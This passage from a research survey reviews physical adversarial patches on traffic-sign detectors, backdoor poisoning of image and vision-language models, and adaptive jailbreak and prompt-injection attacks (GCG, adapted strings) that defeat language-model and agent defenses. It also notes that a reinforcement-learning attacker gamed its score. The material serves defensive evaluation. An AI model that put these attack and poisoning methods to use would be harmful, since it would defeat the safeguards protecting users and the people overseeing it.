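Researchers tested road signs with stickers on them from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees to the side. The most successful stickers made a classifier of US road signs classify a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all 15 tests. In video from a car driving toward the sign, they succeeded in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Against a second classifier, similar stickers succeeded in 80% of the stationary tests and 87.5% of the sampled video frames.

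A different set of stickers, which spelled out words in the style of graffiti, succeeded in ten of the 15 combinations. All five failures were at 10 feet or less, and the stickers worked in all seven combinations from 15 feet outward. Five of the 15 combinations were at 5 feet, a distance that an approaching car reaches only at the end. The 67% average therefore depends heavily on the choice of test positions, and it may understate how often these stickers would work during an approach. From 15 feet outward, the researchers never tested angles beyond 15 degrees, so the results provide little evidence about steep angles at longer range.

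In all these tests the researchers cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled the frame as it did in the images they had used to design the stickers. When they later cropped more loosely, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 70% on the first classifier and from 80% to 60% on the second. The classifiers still failed to recognize a stop sign 90% and 100% of the time, respectively, so the looser crop mainly affected which wrong label they output.

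### From classifiers to detectors

In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the images and videos of these signs for *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues gave no detection rates because they thought the result was too obvious to need statistics.

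They blamed the cropping, because a sign that is tightly cropped and shrunk to a standard size looks much the same from any distance. The test therefore removes most of the variation it is supposed to include. A detector has to locate the sign first and rarely draws its box in exactly the right place, so the pattern reaches the labeling stage shifted or at the wrong scale. Detectors also process more of the sign's surroundings, and those in the test used a higher resolution for the sign than the classifiers did.

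The loose-crop results support part of this explanation, since imprecise cropping weakened the attack. But Eykholt and colleagues had designed the stickers to fool classifiers, so the detectors had succeeded only against a static attack. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical attack that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

Two months later, three of the four researchers built one. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each. They used 12 of the videos to design a pattern, adjusting it to lower Faster R-CNN's average "stop sign" score across all the frames. The search again covered many views, which came from real video.

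Lu and colleagues could fool the detector on a single image with a tiny change, but a pattern that worked across many views needed large, obvious changes. When they digitally inserted such patterns into videos they had not used in the design, the detector missed or mislabeled the signs, and the patterns also fooled YOLO. Printed patterns were less reliable. Of the three they stuck onto a real sign, two fooled the detector only occasionally. The third, which was much more extreme, worked better, although they noted that poor contrast with a tree behind the sign may have helped.

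Attacks on detectors were still possible with a moving camera, although the July paper had suggested they might not be. But the camera's movement made them much harder to hide. That may matter less for road signs than for images on a screen, because drivers are used to seeing graffiti.

### Copying the sticker positions

Stickers positioned for one sign and one model may be badly placed for another. Shua, David and Sharif (2024) ran into this problem in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, which tested whether small changes to the design of traffic signs could make them harder to attack. They wanted to include the 2017 stickers, but the code that chose the positions was not public. They instead placed stickers on signs such as "no overtaking" and "slippery road" in the positions that Eykholt and colleagues had published for a stop sign, and the attack did poorly.

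Shua and colleagues then improved the attack instead of reporting this as a success for their defense. They searched each image for the four positions where square stickers did the most damage and allowed any color instead of only black and white. The new version beat every other attack they tried. Because they changed the positions and the colors together, the comparison does not show how much each contributed. Under the stronger attack, a model trained to resist stickers was right 67.5% of the time with the standard sign designs and 83.9% with the new ones. These tests were digital, with no printed stickers.

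### Testing on thousands of real signs

Photographing printed patches is slow, so most physical studies used only a few objects, while larger studies usually pasted patches onto images with little regard for the scene. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) tried to combine scale with realism in *REAP*, a benchmark of 14,651 traffic signs in real street photographs. It includes the information needed to draw a patch on each sign as it would appear in the scene.

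To work out how a sign was tilted, they fitted a shape to its outline and located four reference points. They compared these with the same points on a flat, front-facing sign to work out how to stretch the patch so that it lay on the sign's surface. A standard template for each kind of sign set the patch's position and its size in inches.

To adjust for lighting, Hingun and colleagues compared the darkest and brightest parts of the photographed sign and calculated a contrast factor α and a brightness offset β. They then changed the patch P to αP + β. On a sign in deep shade, a small α brings the patch's colors closer together. They checked the method against photographs of 11 signs, each in four scenes, with and without a printed patch. Full perspective correction placed the patch's corners more accurately than simpler methods did.

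They assumed an attacker who knows the detector and makes a single patch for all signs of each type. An attack succeeded if the detector had found the original sign but missed or mislabeled it with the patch on. For comparison, they ran a conventional digital test, which placed a clean drawing of each sign at a random spot on a background photograph and rotated it slightly.

A patch 10 inches square succeeded against three ordinary detectors 57% to 89% of the time in the conventional test, but 28% to 39% of the time on the real signs. A type of sign that was especially vulnerable in one test was often not especially vulnerable in the other, so researchers could not correct the conventional figures by subtracting a fixed amount.

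Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches may be less dangerous than researchers had believed. This is convincing for the small patch, but attacks with two 10-by-20-inch patches succeeded 82% to 86% of the time on the real signs. They consider patches of this size too conspicuous to be very worrying, but also say the size is close to that used by Eykholt and colleagues, whose stickers were meant to pass for graffiti rather than go unseen.

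Adversarial training reduced the small patch's success rate to between 0.1% and 13%. The large patches still succeeded 54% and 64% of the time against two of the three adversarially trained detectors, and 4% of the time against the third. The third detector missed fewer signs with patches than without, which suggested it had learned to recognize the patches themselves.

That result made Hingun and colleagues doubt their own attack, so they made a separate patch for each sign. With the small patch, the success rate against the three trained detectors rose from 5% to 16%, from 18% to 28% and from 0.1% to 3%. They call the result an upper limit on what an attacker could do, but that is true only if the search found the best possible patch for each sign, which nobody has shown. They say the finding needs more research.

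Correcting for lighting mattered more than correcting for shape. Without the lighting correction, the attack's success rate was 23 percentage points higher on one detector and 14 points higher on another. A conventional test that pastes a bright, high-contrast patch onto a dim street scene gives the attacker an advantage that a real patch would not have.

### The same patch in a reconstructed scene

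Each photograph in REAP shows a sign from one position, so the benchmark cannot be used to test a single patch as the camera moves around it. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) makes this possible by building a three-dimensional copy of a real scene from photographs. The copy consists of many small, semi-transparent colored blobs, and a program can draw it from new camera positions.

Yuan and Zhang design a patch for one chosen view and attach it to an object in the copy. They recolor some of the blobs already on the object's surface and add new ones for the patch's fine detail. The new blobs must stay close to the surface, or the patch might look right in the chosen view but float in front of the object in others. Additional views without the patch help keep the rest of the scene unchanged.

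To check the method, they printed patches and attached them to objects in seven real scenes: three traffic signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They took about 305 photographs of each scene from many positions and rendered the reconstructed scene from the same positions. They also tested a flat overlay, which warps the patch to match the camera angle and pastes it onto a picture of the clean scene. An attack succeeded if an image classifier gave the wrong label the attacker had chosen.

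| Distance | Angle | Photographs | AdvScene | Flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1–3 m | 45° or more | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
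| 3 m or more | 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

Overall, the overlay overestimated the patch's success rate by only 6.5 percentage points, because large errors in both directions partly cancelled out. Its estimate was too high in two of the eight groups of views and too low in the other six, so a flat test can understate an attack as well as overstate it. In close views from a steep angle, the overlay predicted that the patch would succeed about 60% of the time, but the printed patch almost never did. Yuan and Zhang explain that the overlay preserves a front-facing appearance that a real patch loses when seen from the side.

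The printed patch had the highest success rate in the table, 66.89%, when photographed at the steepest angles from one to three meters away. There were only seven scenes, so one or two objects may account for many of the photographs in a group, and the differences between groups may partly reflect which objects each group contains.

Yuan and Zhang put AdvScene's agreement with the photographs at 99.30%. This figure is 100% minus the difference between the two overall success rates, 45.96% and 45.26%, so it does not measure how often the tests agreed on individual images. If each test succeeded on a different 45 of 100 images, the figure would be 100%, even though the tests disagreed on 90 images.

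The overall rate also hides AdvScene's errors at longer distances. Beyond three meters and at small angles, it predicted a 42.17% success rate, but the printed patches succeeded only 24.70% of the time. Yuan and Zhang suspect that small errors in the reconstruction or the camera position matter more when the object covers few pixels. They based their later conclusions mainly on short and medium distances, where the predictions were closer to the physical results.

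The researchers then tested patches in 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes, using 2,457 views of each that varied the camera's direction, position and zoom. Success was usually highest near the view they had designed the patch for and fell as the camera moved away. Tilting the camera sideways made little difference, because the patch stayed the same size and shape in the image. Larger patches worked more often but still failed when the camera was too far away or too far to the side.

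In the driving scenes, the range of successful views was lopsided because roadside signs stand to one side of the car, so the view gets steeper as the camera moves one way and more direct as it moves the other. The range also differed between the two detectors tested. These results deserve more caution than those for everyday objects, because drivers usually see road signs from well over three meters away, where AdvScene overstated success in the comparison with photographs.

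### Which variation helps the attacker

Yuan and Zhang also examined which random changes an attacker should include when designing a patch. A patch designed without any had almost no success across the range of views. Weak changes helped slightly and strong changes helped a great deal, but even stronger ones brought no consistent further gain.

The kind of variation used in design mattered more. Patches designed with random cropping, rotation, movement, scaling and perspective worked across nearly as wide a range of angles as patches designed with every type of change, though adding the other changes helped across distances. Patches designed only with blur, noise and image compression, or only with reduced camera resolution and fewer color levels, hardly worked in most views. Requiring the patch to be smooth, use printable colors or differ less from the original surface had little effect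 on the range.

Hingun and colleagues had similarly found that adding random color changes and noise while designing a patch made no real difference to its success on their signs. This is consistent with their finding about lighting, which concerned how much a realistic test must account for lighting, not whether an attacker gains by preparing for it. Yuan and Zhang did not vary the lighting in their scenes, so their results cannot be used to compare its effect with that of viewpoint.

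The range of transformations attackers choose therefore affects how convincing a claim of "expectation over transformation" is. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, designed patches that follow the edge of a traffic sign and report that printed versions worked from various distances and angles. Their search used rotations of up to 15 degrees either way and size changes of up to 10%. As a car approaches a sign from 40 feet to 5 feet, the sign's apparent width grows eightfold. The narrow range is reasonable if another program always crops the sign accurately before it is classified, but Lu and colleagues had questioned that assumption in 2017.

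A complete vehicle adds conditions that these tests leave out. Hingun and colleagues' benchmark tests detectors on single images, though they mention that other researchers have demonstrated patch attacks on real autonomous vehicles. Yuan and Zhang did not test driving systems that combine cameras with radar or laser sensors. If a car takes a majority vote over several frames, as Lu and colleagues proposed, a patch that succeeds in 45% of images might lose every vote, or it might win every vote on some of the car's approaches and none on others. Researchers would need to measure success over whole approaches to know which.

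## Backdoor triggers at a fixed place in the image, 2020–2022

A backdoor attacker plants a trigger in the training data, whereas an adversarial patch is used against a finished model. Researchers usually tested a backdoor with the same trigger they had planted, in exactly the same place. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues warned in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) that backdoor attacks were highly sensitive to changes in the test setup and might not work in realistic settings.

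### How researchers plant and test a backdoor

The standard example is BadNets, an attack from 2017. The attacker stamps a small square in the bottom-right corner of some training images and changes their labels to a chosen class, such as "deer." Each pixel of a stamped image is

(1 − α) × original + α × trigger.

In BadNets, α is 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere, so the square replaces the pixels under it. A variant called the Blended Attack uses a smaller α, often 0.2, which leaves a faint overlay. The model trains on both stamped and ordinary images, so it still learns to classify the ordinary ones correctly.

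To measure the attack's success, the researcher stamps the same square in the same corner of test images from other classes and calculates the share that the model labels as deer, which is often close to 100%. This test doesn't show whether the model reacts to the square anywhere in the image or only at that exact position.

### Moving the trigger by a few pixels

In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) tested how moving the trigger affects a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 pixels wide. They added a black-and-gray square, three pixels wide, to a quarter of the training images and trained two common networks, VGG-19 and ResNet-34. They then moved the square around the test images and measured the attack success rate at each position. The rate was 100% at the trained position but fell below 50% when the square moved by two or three pixels.

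The training procedure may have made the backdoor unusually sensitive to the trigger's position. Li and colleagues randomly shifted the training images, a common way to help a network recognize objects in different positions, but they added the trigger square afterward, so it was always in the same place. If an attacker only supplied poisoned images, the victim's own random shifts would move the trigger too.

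Li and colleagues also kept the square in place and changed the brightness of its gray pixels, originally 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Darkening them sharply reduced the attack's success rate, but lightening them had no effect. Other changes in appearance mattered much less. Heavy random noise cut ResNet-34's accuracy on ordinary images from 94.1% to 36.4%, but BadNets still succeeded 100% of the time. Under random changes in hue, contrast, brightness or saturation, three attacks each kept a success rate of at least 92.6%.

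### Flipping and shrinking the image

These results suggested a simple defense. A user who does not know what the trigger looks like can still move it by moving the whole image. Li and colleagues tried flipping every image left to right before classifying it. They also tried ShrinkPad, which shrinks the image by a few pixels and adds black padding at random around it to restore the original size.

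Neither method requires retraining, clean data or access to the model's internals. By comparison, Neural Cleanse, a defense that reconstructs the trigger and then removes the backdoor, took roughly 8 hours on VGG-19 and 22 hours on ResNet-34.

Flipping images cut BadNets' success rate on VGG-19 from 100% to 1.1%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 91.9% to 91.0%. Shrinking images by four pixels cut the success rate to 1.6% but lowered accuracy to 87.6%. A label-consistent attack stamps its trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, so no label looks wrong. Flipping did not weaken this attack because its trigger was symmetrical, but shrinking by four pixels reduced its success rate from 95.6% to 3.7%.

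The attackers in these tests did not expect the defense. An attacker who knew about the flip could stamp a mirrored square in the bottom-left corner, and the flip would move it to the trained position. This would not require retraining the model. Random padding is harder to cancel this way because the attacker cannot predict where the square will end up.

### Training the backdoor for the defense

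Li and colleagues next trained backdoors to withstand both defenses. During training, they randomly flipped the stamped images, shrank them by up to four pixels and padded them. This resembles expectation over transformation, except that the attacker varies the model's training images instead of optimizing the trigger's pattern. The table gives the attack success rates on VGG-19.

| Attack | Training | No defense | Flip | Shrink by 2 pixels | Shrink by 4 pixels |
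|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Fixed trigger | 100.0% | 1.1% | 22.7% | 1.6% |
| BadNets | Transformed | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Blended | Fixed trigger | 100.0% | 0.9% | 40.8% | 1.8% |
| Blended | Transformed | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Label-consistent | Fixed trigger | 95.6% | 95.7% | 67.1% | 3.7% |
| Label-consistent | Transformed | 86.0% | 86.3% | 97.2% | 90.9% |

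On ResNet-34, every attack trained this way succeeded at least 96.4% of the time, with or without a defense. The defense had looked strong only because it was tested against static attacks.

The label-consistent attack lost some strength when there was no defense. Li and colleagues had stamped only a quarter of the images in one class, about 2.5% of the training set, and they attribute the loss to this small number because a varying trigger takes more examples to learn.

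The new attacks had a large advantage because they were trained on the same two transformations that the defender used. In a shorter follow-up, *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that attackers usually don't know how a user will process an image. They propose preparing for a range of common transformations, but they did not test a defense outside that range. The 2020 paper did include a limited test of this kind, in which the success rate fell dramatically when the defender shrank images by more than the four pixels the attacker had prepared for.

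Li and colleagues therefore advise defenders to shrink images by more than the attacker expects. A defender cannot know how much that is, and shrinking by four pixels already lowered VGG-19's accuracy by up to 4.3 percentage points. Attackers lose little by preparing for more shrinking. BadNets and the Blended Attack still succeeded about 100% of the time against four-pixel shrinking when their training had included shrinking by larger amounts.

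The attacker in the experiment also controlled the ordinary training images, which Li and colleagues transformed along with the stamped ones. If they had transformed only the stamped images, the model might have learned to treat the black padding as a trigger, and the defense itself would have set off the backdoor. Transforming both made the comparison cleaner, but an attacker who only contributes poisoned data could not transform the ordinary images.

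The same approach worked less well in *Poison Ink* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which trained several backdoors with random transformations but stamped 10% of the images instead of 25%. On CIFAR-10, BadNets succeeded 99.98% of the time after a flip but only 22% after shrinking and padding. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a 15-degree rotation reduced its success rate to 6.08%. Zhang and colleagues were comparing BadNets with their own attack, and the smaller share of stamped images may explain part of the difference.

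Training with transformations worked much better for FTrojan, an attack that hides its trigger in an image's fine detail, raising its success rate after shrinking and padding from 9.99% to 99.07%. Zhang and colleagues found that another attack became more resistant to rotation but still failed under other changes. Training with transformations can defeat the shrinking and padding defense, but it does not reliably protect every backdoor against every transformation.

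In their 2021 follow-up, Li and colleagues also printed stamped CIFAR-10 images and photographed them from near and far. The model with the ordinary BadNets backdoor classified the photographs correctly, while the one trained with transformations labeled them all as deer. The paper shows only a few photographs and gives no success rate, so the attack can work on photographs of printed images, but how often it does is unknown from this test.

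### A rotation as the trigger

Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *BATT*, used the transformation itself as the trigger. They rotated 5% of the training images 16 degrees counterclockwise and gave them the attacker's label. They rotated the rest by random angles of up to 10 degrees either way and kept the correct labels, so that the model would not react to every rotation. In another version, the trigger was a shift of six pixels to the right, and they shifted the other images by up to three pixels.

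The rotation and shift backdoors both succeeded more than 99.6% of the time on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. On CIFAR-10, the models' accuracy on ordinary images was 90.35% with the rotation backdoor and 91.74% with the shift backdoor, compared with 92.26% for a model without a backdoor. Xu and colleagues also photographed real traffic signs at several angles. The model labeled every sign at the trigger angle as a 30 speed limit and classified the others correctly, but the researchers again gave no count.

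BATT adds no suspicious patch for defenses to detect. One defense that repairs models by further training cut BadNets' success rate on the traffic signs to 0.21% but left both versions of BATT at 99.99%. Another reduced BadNets to 0.14% but the BATT versions only to 62% and 64%.

BATT also depends on a particular angle, 16 degrees. Its success rate fell at other angles, though nearby ones often still worked. Testing at 16 degrees is fair if the attacker can edit the image or tilt the sign. Xu and colleagues did not test random rotation as a defense. It would sometimes undo the attacker's tilt, but could also rotate a clean image to the trigger angle.

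The same study shows that a backdoor trained to withstand transformations can be easier to notice, because it lowers the model's accuracy on unaltered images. On the traffic signs, a model with ordinary BadNets classified 97.39% of those images correctly, compared with 92.23% for a model with Li and colleagues' more robust version.

### Trigger positions in recent benchmarks

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, compared attacks and defenses in 11,492 combinations. They noted that most research on poisoned training data still assumed the same trigger in training and testing. In a separate experiment, they trained BadNets models with the trigger at the center or in one of the four corners, then tested each model with the trigger at each of the five positions.

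On CIFAR-10, a backdoor trained with its trigger in the top-left corner also responded to a trigger in the top-right corner, but not to one in either bottom corner. This pattern did not appear on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The top-right and bottom-left corners are equally far from the top-left, so the distance between the training and test positions, which Wu and colleagues link to failures, does not by itself explain the CIFAR-10 result. Random left-right flips during training, a common practice, could explain it because they would put the trigger in both top corners. Backdoors generally tolerated more change when the attacker had poisoned more of the training data.

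Placing the trigger in a fixed corner was still a common default in 2026. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) uses a three-pixel-wide white square in the bottom-right corner, citing common settings in the literature. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) tests its detector on several backdoors, some of which use a larger white square in the same corner.

Some papers include a small comparison of trigger positions. *BadBone* (2026) normally puts its trigger in the bottom-right corner but reports almost the same result at the center. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests all four corners, the center and random placement, and reports that its attack works in every case. These comparisons show that an attacker can plant a backdoor with the trigger in different positions, but they don't appear to include the harder test of planting it with the trigger in one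 position and activating it with the trigger in another.

Random placement can greatly increase the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images, puts a patch of visual noise at random positions. When about 1% of the training examples were poisoned, the patch never made LLaVA-1.5 give the attacker's chosen refusal. At about 5%, it did so 99.3% of the time. The same increase in poisoning raised the success rate for making the model call a car a banana from 17.1% to 64.8%.

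A faint picture blended across the whole image produced refusals 97.3% of the time with only 1% poisoning. *BackdoorVLM* attributes this to the larger altered area. It does not test the noise patch alone at a fixed position, so the results do not show how much of the patch's weakness came from its size rather than its random placement.

A few studies do move the trigger after training. *ConSeg* (2025), which attacks models that label every pixel in a scene, reports that its backdoor still works when the trigger is far from its trained position. At the greatest distance, 230 pixels, only two test images were suitable, so that result is weak evidence. *DETOUR* (2026) studies object detectors and finds that training with the trigger at two positions widens the area where it works, but only near those positions. On one detector, DETR, the trigger worked about equally well throughout an 80-by-80-pixel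 region. *DETOUR* calls this "location-agnostic," although the region was close to the corner where the trigger was during training.

Tests of defenses have also begun to vary the trigger's position. *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that its method for removing poisoned examples works on both centered and randomly placed patches. This is a broader test than always placing the trigger in the same corner, but the attacks still do not adapt to the defense.

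Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, argue that a high success rate with the original trigger may only show that the model has memorized it. They propose measuring a "trigger generalization gap":

max(0, success with the trained trigger − average success with triggers absent from training).

Their own attack has a small gap, but they choose the new triggers by checking that a substitute model represents them much like the original. The result shows that an attacker can find several triggers for one backdoor, but it doesn't show that the backdoor survives changes the attacker doesn't control.

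A backdoor with a low average success rate can also be harmful. In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) weakened backdoors by retraining the models on triggered images with the correct labels. Four existing defenses then classified the models as clean. Riaz and Yu assume that the attacker supplied the model and kept a copy, so the attacker can try many altered images in private and submit only one that works. In their tests, a gradient search needed substantially fewer steps to reach the attacker's target class on these models than on clean ones.

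## Language-model defenses tested on fixed lists of attacks, 2023–2025

By 2020 nearly every new image-classifier defense that Tramèr and colleagues examined came with an attack designed for it. Most researchers who built defenses for language models over the next few years skipped this step. They collected prompts that had worked on earlier models and counted how many still succeeded, or ran a standard attack program without adapting it to the defense. Nasr and colleagues considered this testing worse than the testing of image defenses ten years earlier.

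### Why researchers went back to fixed lists

An attacker can adjust every pixel of an image slightly in the direction that increases the model's error. In text, the attacker can only swap one whole token (a word or piece of a word) for another.

The best-known way to search for attack text using gradients is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). It looks for a string of tokens that makes the model start its answer with a phrase the attacker chose. At each step, it uses the gradient to list promising replacements for each token, tries a random sample of them and keeps the best. Replacing a token is a large change, and the gradient predicts its effect poorly, so much of the search is trial and error. In the original settings, GCG took 500 steps with 512 trials each, or 256,000 runs of the model, to find a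 string of 20 tokens.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, estimated that this cost five to six orders of magnitude more than an image attack. They also tried to adapt GCG to a defense. Its strings usually look like gibberish, so a filter can reject text that a language model finds improbable. For a text of n tokens, the filter calculates

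log perplexity = −(1/n) × sum over i of log p(token i | all earlier tokens)

and rejects the text if the result is above a threshold. This caught almost every string from ordinary GCG.

Jain and colleagues then added low perplexity as a second goal for GCG and varied its weight. At the highest weight at which the attack still worked, nearly all the strings passed a filter that scored the whole prompt. Only 20% passed a stricter filter that scored ten tokens at a time, though that filter also rejected about 9% of ordinary requests. An image attack would probably have met both goals easily. Jain and colleagues could not tell whether filters worked better for text than for images or whether the search was too weak.

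In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found a way to tell whether attacks fail because the model is robust or because the attacks are weak. They took passages from Wikipedia, put up to a million different token sequences in front of each, and recorded cases where a sequence made the small model GPT-2 continue with a very unlikely word. Every case therefore had at least one known solution. They then gave the cases to two attacks that predated GCG. The better one solved 11.1% of them, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. When the researchers attacked models that accept pictures by altering the picture, they got toxic output every time. A failed text attack was therefore very weak evidence that a model was safe.

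GCG was stronger than those two attacks, but Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, described searches of this kind as extremely inefficient and close to random. People were better at finding jailbreaks because they could use role-play, persuasion or a long conversation, which are hard to express as a formula for a program to optimize. Rando and colleagues add that success is harder to measure than it is for image classifiers, because somebody has to judge whether an answer is harmful, while a program can check whether a classifier has mislabeled a cat.

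Published attack prompts were convenient for testing defenses because anyone could download them, each took one run of the model, and different teams could compare their results. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models*, warned that handwritten prompts were hard to adapt and could therefore make defenses look too strong. With only five training examples, their gradient search reached an average success rate of about 50% on Llama 2 across several tasks and attack goals. The handwritten prompts they compared it with failed under the same conditions.

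### Eight defenses for agents

Prompt injection against agents is easier to score than a jailbreak because a tester can check whether the agent used the tool the attacker wanted. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) used this check in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, which they believed was the first study of adaptive attacks on such agents. They tested two small agents, based on Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, on 100 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark in which a tool returns text containing an attacker's instruction.

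Three of the eight defenses tried to detect injections: a trained classifier, a language model asked whether the text contained an injection, and a perplexity filter. Four changed the agent's input by adding a warning, putting markers around the tool's text, repeating the user's request after that text, or paraphrasing the text. The eighth fine-tuned the agent on examples of injections it had resisted. Zhan and colleagues tested all eight on the Vicuna agent and six on the Llama agent, whose input format already separated tool text from the rest.

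They gave each defense its own version of the search. Against the two model-based detectors, they minimized

α × (attack loss) + (1 − α) × (detection loss),

so that the string had to steer the agent and also look harmless, or they alternated between the two goals. To beat paraphrasing, they trained one string to control the agent and a second to make the paraphraser copy the first one out intact. For the perplexity filter, they used a method that builds the string from left to right and favors natural-sounding text.

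Every adapted attack succeeded more than 50% of the time. The trained classifier caught 61% of the plain injections, but only 1% of the adapted ones on the Vicuna agent and 10% on the Llama agent.

Part of the increase came from using a stronger attack rather than from adapting it to the defense. The plain injections had succeeded only 9% of the time on the Llama agent even without a defense. To isolate the effect of adaptation, Zhan and colleagues also tested two defenses against GCG strings built for an undefended agent. These strings succeeded 24% of the time against the perplexity filter on Vicuna, compared with 76% for adapted strings, and 8% of the time against paraphrasing on Llama, compared with 54% for adapted strings.

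The perplexity filter scored the tool's response as a whole. Jain and colleagues had already found in 2023 that this kind of filter was easy to pass, so the new result provides little evidence about how well the stricter filter works.

Zhan and colleagues gave the attackers full access to the agent and the defense, and each adapted string controlled only the agent's next action. Some cases required two steps, in which the agent collected private data and then sent it to the attacker. On the Vicuna agent, the adapted strings raised the average success rate of the first step from 62% to 90%, but the second step succeeded only 75% of the time, below the 81% for plain injections with no defense. The study did not measure utility or test combinations of defenses.

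### One injected request

Two months later, Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, found another fixed condition in the original tests. They looked closely at two defenses that fine-tune a model. StruQ trains the model to follow instructions in one marked section of its input and treat the other section as data. SecAlign trains the model on inputs that contain an injection, teaching it to prefer an answer that follows the user over one that follows the attacker.

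The designers had reported that GCG succeeded 4% of the time against StruQ and never against SecAlign. But in nearly all of their tests, the attacker was trying to make the model print the same short phrase.

Jia and colleagues varied both the user's task and the attacker's. They combined seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarization, into 4,900 pairs and built a second set from multiple-choice questions. They scored each attack from 0 to 1 by how well the model performed the attacker's task. Because GCG is slow, they ran it on only 50 pairs from the first set and 25 from the second.

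| Defense | Attack | Seven language tasks | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary GCG | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StruQ | Ordinary GCG | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| StruQ | Adapted GCG | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | Ordinary GCG | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| SecAlign | Adapted GCG | 0.46 | 0.88 |

The adapted attack imitated the special tokens that separate the sections of the input. Both defenses delete those tokens from untrusted text, so the attack used other tokens whose representations in the model are most similar to theirs.

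Even without adaptation, ordinary GCG did far better than the designers had reported. Fixing the attacker's goal in advance helped the defenses here, probably because refusing to print one phrase is much easier than refusing any task an attacker might choose. A fixed task usually helps the attack instead.

Adapting an attack did not always help. A handwritten attack that combined several known tricks scored between 0.03 and 0.14 against StruQ and SecAlign, compared with about 0.5 against the original model. Adapting it raised the scores slightly for StruQ and lowered them for SecAlign. Both defenses therefore gave real protection against handwritten injections.

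StruQ and SecAlign also made the models worse at ordinary work. Their designers had compared the defended and undefended models with a much older model, found similar results and concluded that the defenses did no harm. Jia and colleagues compared the defended models directly with the one they were built from. A language model acting as judge preferred StruQ's answers only 22% of the time and SecAlign's 36% of the time. On the seven language tasks, the average score fell from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and 0.48 with SecAlign.

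Detectors had a similar problem. Researchers often report the area under the curve, which is the chance that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random clean input. This measure does not show whether the detector's threshold is set sensibly. The detector PromptGuard scored 0.92 but flagged 89% of the clean inputs. Another detector, Attention Tracker, ranked the multiple-choice attacks perfectly but missed 69% of them. An adaptive attack made it miss all of them.

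### One loop, four kinds of search

These studies relied mainly on gradients. Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published a broader test in October 2025. They argued that nobody needed a new kind of attack, because most existing attacks already follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate prompts, scores how well each one works, selects the most promising and uses them to update the next round. The researchers tried four versions of this loop.

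The gradient version was GCG. Nasr and colleagues considered gradient attacks on text unreliable and used this one against a single defense.

In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacker is a language model. In each session, it sends a prompt to the defended system, receives the response and a score, analyzes what went wrong and tries again, for five rounds. The researchers ran 32 sessions for each case and adjusted the attacker's weights to favor whatever had scored well. They also gave it the methods section of the paper describing the defense.

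A learning attacker can exploit a flawed score. Against StruQ, it earned a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which made the model more likely to echo the phrase but gave the researchers no information about the defense. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

The search version stores past attempts and gives some of them to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, which writes new ones. It doesn't change any weights. Another model rates each attempt from 1 to 10, because a simple success-or-failure result would give the program nothing to improve on until the first success. Each case allowed 800 queries, but the search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200.

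People carried out the fourth version in an online contest.

### Twelve defenses in four families

**Prompting.** Some defenses change only the model's input text. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) proposed putting delimiters around untrusted text, inserting a special marker throughout it, or encoding it, so that the model can identify where it came from. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), inserted markers work mainly by breaking up the tokens of phrases that trigger injections.

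Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. One successful attack presented the malicious action as a prerequisite for the user's request, so repeating the request did not help.

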